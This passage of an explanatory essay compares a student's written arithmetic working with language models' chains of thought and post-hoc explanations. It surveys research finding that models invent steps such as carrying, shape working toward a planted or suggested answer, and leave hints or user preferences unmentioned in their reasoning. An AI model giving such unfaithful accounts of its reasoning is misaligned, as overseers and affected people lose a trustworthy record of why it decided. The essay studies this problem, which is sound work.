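If the student adds the units, writes 5, puts a small 1 above the tens column and then reads that 1 when she adds the tens, her writing is part of the calculation. If somebody secretly changed the 1 to a 2 before she reached the tens, she would add 3, 5 and 2 and answer 105. If she had done the sum in her head and written "carry the 1" afterwards, changing that line would not affect her answer. Lipton's description of human explanations as post hoc therefore fits a line written afterwards better than the working she relied on, although even that working may leave out steps she did in her head.

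Putting thoughts into words might also change them. Psychologists have mostly studied this with speech, comparing people who do a task in silence with people who think aloud, which means saying whatever comes to mind without trying to explain it. Across 94 such comparisons with nearly 3,500 people, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. Some researchers still dispute the result for thinking aloud, because they have found that talking impairs performance on certain tasks, such as recognising faces.

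"Show your working" is closer to a request for an explanation, since the student is writing for a marker. The instruction may therefore change her method as well as improve her answers. To add 36 and 59 in a shop, she might add 60 and take away 1, but in an exam she might write the sum in columns and carry the 1 because her teacher rewards that method. Her working would then accurately report how she did the exam question, but it would be a poor guide to how she usually adds.

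When experimenters checked the accounts people gave afterwards of their thinking, they found substantial forgetting or invention in every task they tried. Nisbett and Wilson also expect such reports to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget the details and fall back on the usual explanation.

The teacher can reduce these problems by asking right away about this particular sum. If the teacher asks, "How do you add two-digit numbers?", the student can recite a rule without remembering anything she did. Ericsson and Simon also warn against questions that contain the answer. A student who remembers nothing can say yes to "Did you carry the 1?" It is harder to answer "Tell me everything you remember thinking" without remembering, so a student who mentions the carry in reply gives better evidence that she remembers it.

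Even the open question works less well for a method she learned at school. She has heard her teacher go through the steps of column addition many times, so she could describe them convincingly whether or not she had just used them.

### Children who said they had added

Answer times give the teacher a way to check. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern used them in a 1998 experiment described in Siegler's *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (2006). They gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 to get 23 and then subtract 5, or notice that the two fives cancel and answer 18 straight away.

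The researchers tested 39 children and continued with the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first session. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. After each problem they said how they had solved it, and the researchers compared this with a video recording and the time they had taken:

- If a child took at least eight seconds, and her words and behaviour showed her adding and subtracting all three numbers, the researchers recorded that she had computed the answer.
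- If she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of computing and said she hadn't added or subtracted, they recorded the shortcut.
- If she answered within four seconds and showed no sign of computing, but said she had computed the answer, they recorded an "unconscious shortcut".

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported using it. The average time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before a child first used the shortcut unconsciously to less than three seconds on that problem. Within five problems, 80% of the children were reporting the shortcut, so they evidently had the words to describe it.

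Some children got long runs of problems in which the last two numbers always cancelled. On the three problems just before they first reported the shortcut, they used it unconsciously, while still describing their old method, 80% of the time, compared with 9% over the whole experiment. So their reports were most often wrong while they were changing methods.

Siegler concludes that the insight was unconscious at first. The evidence depends on the four-second limit, which seems reasonable because computing took 12 seconds on average, but a quick child might sometimes compute an easy problem in under four. A child may also have noticed the shortcut and said she had added because she thought she was supposed to. Her report would still be false, but because of politeness or caution rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

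Children's reports can still be useful. Siegler says that asking children as young as five about their methods immediately after each problem has given valid information without changing how they work. The researchers based much of their own classification on such reports, but didn't accept any that conflicted with how long the child took.

A teacher could do something similar by timing a student on 36 + 59 and 36 + 57. Both sums require a carry, so a student who always adds column by column should take about as long on each. Rounding up is easier with 59, which is one short of 60, than with 57, which is three short. If the student is much faster whenever a number ends in 9, and still says that she carried, she is probably rounding up and subtracting. The teacher would need many such pairs, since a single quick answer could be luck or a sum the student remembered.

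### Should a machine have to explain more than a person?

If people are often wrong about their own reasons, it may seem unfair to demand true ones from a machine. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes this complaint. It grants that transparency matters, but argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to oppose it:

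1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, the concern is mistaken.

Some research suggests that people overestimate how well they understand one another. Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who note that judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. The researchers think people object more to unexplained algorithms than to unexplained human decisions because people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

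The first premise is only partly true. Suppose a loan officer and the bank's neural network both refuse the same applicant. The network is easier to study in one respect, because the bank can read all its parameters and run it on 10,000 altered applications within hours, which nobody can do with the officer. But if the officer calculated that the monthly repayments would take half the applicant's income, she can remember that calculation and report it. The network's refusal letter comes from a separate program, which has no record of how the network reached its decision. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that the officer may also know roughly how much weight she gives to income, though she is much less likely to know whether she is stricter just before lunch.

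The second premise is weaker, because we might have good reasons to ask more of machines even if people are just as opaque. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that a double standard is justified in some situations. In the bank's case, one possible reason is that a fault in the network affects everyone who applies, while a loan officer's strange prejudice affects only her own customers. Another is Lipton's point that a model that fails on cases people find easy needs a supervisor.

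People can also be held to the reasons they give. If the loan officer tells one applicant that a missed payment ruled him out, then approves his neighbour with the same record, the second decision is evidence against her explanation and she will have to account for it. Knowing this, she may apply the rule more carefully next time, even if it wasn't her real reason the first time, so giving the explanation can make it true of her later decisions. Mentioning missed payments in a letter won't change how the network treats them.

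Another reply is that people design models and can choose simpler ones. In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a 2021 blog post, Jessica Hullman discusses an argument by her co-blogger Keith. He accepts that people can't explain how they recognise a handwritten 2, but doesn't think this excuses a model that nobody can understand. He sees a model as an abstraction, like the flat triangles that navigators use for short distances, which people can understand even though the world itself may be too complicated. Hullman isn't sure she follows the distinction. She points out that a single unit of a neural network is also a simple abstraction, and understanding it may not help with the network as a whole. But she agrees that people need some understanding of a model to find its faults. Keith's argument is strongest when a simple model predicts as well as a complicated one. Rudin thinks banks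 and courts should use the simple model in those cases.

Zerilli and colleagues have a fair point against anyone who accepts a plausible sentence from a loan officer but demands a complete causal history from a network. The bank could avoid this inconsistency by testing both in the same way. It could give each of them 100 invented applications, calculate how much each fact affected the decisions, and compare the results with the officer's stated reasons and the network's letters. If either named the wrong causes, it would not help a refused applicant that the other did too.

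### Did she carry the 1?

The student's sum is better suited to self-report than most of the tasks Nisbett and Wilson studied. They expect people to identify the real cause correctly when it is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes to confuse it with. They also expect accuracy where a culture has clear rules about what should lead to what and people get regular feedback on whether they are following them. School arithmetic fits that description well. If the student did carry, she had to attend to the 1, and she would expect to mention it.

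But the same conditions make it easy for the student to write her line without carrying. Any classmate could have guessed that she would write "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1", because their teacher taught them to write that. If most of the class do carry, the line will usually be accurate. Even before reading it, though, the teacher would have been nearly as confident that the student carried, so the line adds little to what the teacher already knew about how the student got 95.

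The teacher would learn more from an unusual answer. If the student had written "36 and 60 is 96, take away 1", the teacher would have good reason to believe her, since the class hadn't learned that method and using it might have lost her a mark. The student could still have carried first and thought of the other method afterwards, but she would have no obvious reason to write that one down instead.

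The best evidence for the line she did write is on the rest of the page. A small 1 above the tens column, where she would need it, suggests that she used it to get the answer. If the page has only the finished line, the teacher can ask her straight away what she remembers doing with this sum, then give her a few more sums and time them. If she says she carried, and takes no longer over 36 + 57 than over 36 + 59, the teacher can reasonably believe her.

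## Judging a language model that writes out its reasoning

If you ask a chatbot how it added 36 and 59, it may answer much as the student did, that the units make 15 and the 1 is carried. The teacher looked for a small 1 above the tens column because a 1 written there before the answer could have helped to produce it. With a language model, too, it matters whether the working came before or after the answer.

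A language model computes each new piece of text from all the text so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model writes that the longest side is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. When it writes 30, the 13 is already part of the text it is working from. A model that had to answer at once would need to find the third side and add up all three while computing a single piece of text, and its layers allow only a limited number of steps. Writing a chain of thought first therefore often improves the answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones.

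This order allows the chain to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that it does. The model may have memorized that this triangle has a perimeter of 30 and written the steps anyway. Barez and colleagues also mention experiments in which models solved more problems after writing rows of dots. The dots contain no reasoning but let a model do more calculations, so some of the benefit of a chain may not come from its content.

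An explanation that you request after the answer can't have affected it at all. At best, it is an accurate report.

### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They told the model to answer in one word, and it wrote 95. Using attribution graphs, they traced the answer to two parallel routes.

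One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other route found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5, because the model had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results give the answer.

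The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but the graph contained no such procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the model had to work out how to add "in its head" without such explanations to copy.

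The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding and isn't merely active while the adding happens.

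The model's account of 36 + 59 is a good justification, since carrying does give 95. It is also partly accurate, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But as far as the graph shows, it is not a faithful report. Barez and colleagues treat the case as an incomplete chain of thought, a type they describe as "lossy, not false". That classification seems wrong for two reasons. The model wrote its account after the answer, so it wasn't a chain of thought that could have helped produce the answer. The account also includes a step, carrying, that apparently never happened, which is worse than leaving a step out.

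For the same reason, the case doesn't show what would have happened if the model had written the columns out first. It might then have used the 1 it had written. We also can't infer much about other sums or models from one sum by one old model. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of what the model does. They could have missed a route that carries the 1, although the two routes they found are enough to account for the answer.

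### Working written before the answer

The study also includes problems where the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. In one that required the square root of 0.64, the written reasoning was faithful, because the graph contained features for the square root of 64, the step the model had written down.

When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote down a value as if it had calculated it, but the researchers found no sign of a calculation. They then gave it a similar problem in which it had to multiply this cosine by 5, and added that a person had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the graph, it had found the 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

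The researchers then changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's working changed too, and always led to the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the working still gave √64 as 8. You could run this check without looking inside the model, because it only requires changing the suggestion and reading the working.

Lindsey and colleagues describe these problems as somewhat artificial, and they had a good idea of what they would find. But the same model wrote real working for one problem and invented working for another, and a reader who couldn't calculate the cosine could not have told them apart from the text.

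### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies everything that was causally important to the answer and correctly describes how those things led to it. It doesn't have to list every calculation in the network. They divide this into four conditions, which the triangle can illustrate:

| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle chain could fail |
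|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each written step makes a difference to the answer | Someone changes the 13 to 14, and the model still writes 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the written steps | The question contains the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies the 32 |
| Completeness | The chain includes every important cause | The model relied on remembering this triangle, but wrote only the calculation |
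| Soundness | The steps are good reasoning | The model finds the longest side by adding 5 and 12 |

Researchers can test whether a written step is relevant by editing the chain and letting the model continue from there. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" didn't change a model's answer that √144 is 12. Sometimes a model corrects a step without saying so. It may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then use 13 in the next step. A reader who followed the written steps would get a perimeter of 33, but the model gets 30, so it can't have used the 16.

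These tests are harder to interpret when the answer does change. An edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, and Barez and colleagues warn that the edit may simply have confused the model.

Soundness doesn't belong with the other conditions. Barez and colleagues say it isn't a strict requirement, because a model may itself reason badly, but then call all four conditions necessary. The student who simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes faithfully reported unsound reasoning. A developer who wants to know how a model went wrong needs a report like hers, so soundness is better used to test whether the written reasoning justifies the answer.

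### Does the model mention the hint?

Researchers usually test whether the written reasoning is complete by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known results are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, and James Chua and Owain Evans compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one. *Lie to Me*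 (Young, 2026) then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows how often a model acknowledged the hint when it had influenced the answer. For Young's study, it includes only the models with the lowest and highest rates.

| Experiment | Model | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
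| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 7% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with quite different figures, so the result depends on the hints and on how researchers judge the written reasoning. Young reports that three ways of judging the same 10,276 answers gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than those between studies.

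Young asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. A model's family and training were better predictors than its size of how often it acknowledged hints. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint was an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%) or an answer the user favoured (53.9%). Young had expected the lowest rates for hints hidden in a question's metadata or in leaked grading code.

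A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that the final answer is shorter and leaves out most of the chain. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

### Preferences hidden in a user's emails

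Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested models in a situation closer to ordinary use. They asked 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, and included information about which side the user was on. Sometimes a summary stated the user's views, and sometimes the model had to infer them from material such as emails or browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, meaning a program that fetches material for the model.

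Gema and colleagues also set a higher standard than earlier studies. They counted a chain only if it contained an explicit decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, because a chain could include the fact that the user is conservative and then an argument for the conservative side, with nothing linking the two.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. An instruction to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap in some models, but in one family this was mainly because the models became less open in their reasoning about preferences in the user's message.

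The exact rates are uncertain for two reasons. First, a second language model that judged the same chains gave higher figures for every model tested, although its judgments supported the same main findings. Second, only about half of the answers (43% to 58%, depending on the condition) matched the user's views. Gema and colleagues excluded questions on which a model took a firm position without knowing those views, but some of the remaining answers may have matched them by chance. In those cases the user's views had no effect on the answer, so a chain that doesn't mention them leaves nothing out.

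Still, the pattern held in every model. If the bank's model fetches an applicant's file and reads her emails, it gets its information in the form these models were least likely to acknowledge. A clerk who reads the chain of thought might never find out that something in the emails swayed the decision.

### How many papers rely on chains of thought?

Barez and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of how a model works. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read excerpts from each paper and assign it to one of five levels:

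- No claim: the paper doesn't call chains of thought interpretable, explainable or transparent.
- Rhetorical: it does so only in passing, and deleting the words would change nothing else.
- Presentational: it shows chains to people as explanations, but none of its results depend on their being true.
- Methodological: part of its method depends on chains reflecting what happens inside the model, as when researchers read a chain to diagnose an error.
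- Safety or deployment: it relies on chains for oversight, or to argue that a system is safe enough to use.

GPT-4o assigned 18.6% of the papers to the methodological level and 3.1% to the safety level. According to Barez and colleagues, the central claims of these papers, 21.7% of the total, would fail if the chains of thought were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (14 of 37). In law and finance it was 3 of 13.

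A person then classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of each other on 80 papers. But GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels where the person did not, and the person thought that 9 of those made no claim at all. Most of them used chains for a technical purpose, such as giving a model feedback during training, without saying that the chains explained anything.

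At GPT-4o's overall rate, about 22 papers in a sample of 100 would be in the top two levels, so nearly half of those 22 may not have belonged there. If the sample is typical, the true share could be closer to 12% than to 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that should have counted. Even 12% would be about one paper in eight, which is enough to support the warning from Barez and colleagues. They want anyone who offers a chain of thought as an explanation to test it and report the result, though they don't want people to stop using chains of thought.

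### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting the hint doesn't make a chain unfaithful. A network does many calculations at once, and a chain that compresses them into a few sentences must leave some out. A chain that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

They first repeated the usual experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains left out the hint that had changed the answer. They then tested those chains in two other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer for more than 20% of the chains in many of the set-ups and for 60% in one of them. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step of its chain and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B,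 at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

Many of these chains therefore had some effect on the answer, but a chain can affect an answer and still leave out the main reason for it. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to collect arguments for C, and those arguments lead it to choose C. The hint has affected the answer through the chain, but the chain never mentions it, so a reader can't tell why the model looked for arguments for C. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this kind of influence using causal mediation analysis, a method that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it.

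Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer the same questions many times and calculated the probability that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 chains, the probability was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the others. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since a model hiding the hint wouldn't reveal it on another attempt. More attempts hardly raised the probability when they put the hint in the metadata or marked the answer with black squares.

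A model could score about 90% even if most of its chains omitted the hint. If each chain independently has a one in eight chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%. But a person who asks a chatbot a question normally gets only one chain, which would omit the hint seven times out of eight. The result does show that the model can mention the hint, which is useful for developers who want to train it to do so more often.

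Part of the dispute is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness, so for them an incomplete chain is unfaithful by definition. They also accept that hint experiments can exaggerate the problem. Whether an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. An incomplete explanation can be useful, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations do help observers predict their answers. But if a bank's model refuses an applicant partly because she is a woman, and its chain accurately lists her income and her missed payment but not her sex, it omits the one fact that would let her challenge the decision.

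### When would a chain count as self-interpretation?

The philosopher Chalmers asks in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) what it would take for a model to interpret itself. He wants researchers to be able to keep a log of what a system treats as true, its goals and the probabilities it assigns. A list of the system's active concepts wouldn't be enough, because the same concepts would be active in a bank's model whether it represented the fact that a certain group is often refused loans or had the goal of refusing that group loans.

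A chain of thought has an advantage here because it already consists of sentences, which can distinguish a fact from a goal. Chalmers says that if the parts of a chain accurately reflected parts of the internal reasoning, the chain would count as a sort of self-interpretation. At best, it could serve as the log he wants.

Chalmers doesn't think current chains of thought are good enough, because they are often unfaithful and likely to leave out a great deal. We also learn little from them about systems that don't use them to reason. He sees even less reason to expect an explanation to match what happened inside the model when the model writes it only after answering. The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 is an explanation of this kind.

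By his standard, the word "interpretable" could apply to a particular chain, such as the one for the square root of 0.64, once someone has checked it against the model's internal steps, but not to every model that writes out its reasoning.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

An explanation given afterwards could still be accurate if the model had some access to what it had just done. As it writes, a language model stores some results of its earlier calculations as well as the words, and *Latent Introspection* (2026) quotes an argument that later calculations can use those results. When someone asks the model how it got 95, traces of the two routes may still be available to it.

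In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report on their own internal states. He set four criteria for a genuine report. First, it must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly calls itself a language model because it learned to write that sentence would fail this criterion. Third, the information must come from inside the model, not from reading its own earlier output. Fourth, the model must have registered the state as its own before reporting it, and not just produced a word that was already active.

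To check a model's report about its internal activity, one researcher changed that activity in a known way. In one trial, he recorded the model's activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. He then added the difference to the model's activity during another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred one.

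Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Lindsey tested, succeeding about 20% of the time even at the most favourable layer and strength. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have made up any further details they gave about the experience. He also has only indirect evidence for his last criterion.

In another experiment, he inserted "bread" as the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into its activity before that point, the model accepted the answer as intended. So its reply depended on more than the text. It was apparently checking the answer against a record of its earlier activity, which he had falsified. The people who defended photographs they hadn't chosen made a similar mistake, but that experimenter had changed only what they saw.

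Others have since repeated the injection experiment. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models you can download also detect that something is unusual, but often make up what it is. After Rivera and Africa gave models a little extra training, the models detected up to 95.5% of injections and correctly named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. The poor results without such training may therefore reflect what developers have trained models to do more than what models can do.

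But noticing a planted concept is much easier than describing a method, which these experiments don't test. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar distinction for people, who may know what they were thinking about without knowing how they reached a judgement. To describe its method, a model that could report "something about 92" while adding 36 and 59 would still have to identify this as an estimate and report that a separate route had supplied the final digit, 5.

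### Descriptions written by a second model

Researchers can train another model to describe a model's internal activity in words, rather than rely on the model's own account. Anthropic introduced one such method, called natural language autoencoders, in 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives a record of the model's activity at a single point and writes a short description in English. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activity. Training rewards the first copy when the second copy's reconstruction is close to the original.

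The method scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 means perfect reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that these scores aren't good evidence that the descriptions are true, because the second copy only needs enough information to identify the activity, and a false description can provide that.

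In the sum example, suppose the first copy writes "carrying the 1" whenever the model uses its feature for 6 and 9. If it does this consistently, the second copy can learn to treat those words as a name for that activity and reconstruct it perfectly, even though the model never carries anything.

Anthropic's researchers try to keep the descriptions readable by first training the first copy on summaries of the text that the model was processing, and by penalising it for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Šekrst and Geld reply that this keeps the English fluent without making it accurate. They see the same problem with chains of thought, which a model learns to produce alongside a process and which people then read as a report on that process.

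Their criticism applies to the reconstruction score, but the researchers also used other checks. In one, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and, according to the description, planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

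Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect the activity to what the model does next, but say they don't show whether the activity is a belief, a plan or just a tendency to produce a certain word. This hardly matters for the couplet, because a reader still learns something true from the description about why the line ended in "rabbit". It would matter more if the bank's model refused an applicant and a description said that it "believed she would not repay". To check that, the bank would have to change the description, alter the model's activity to match, and see whether the refusal changed. If it did, the bank would know that this activity affected the decision, but not whether "belief" was the right word for it.
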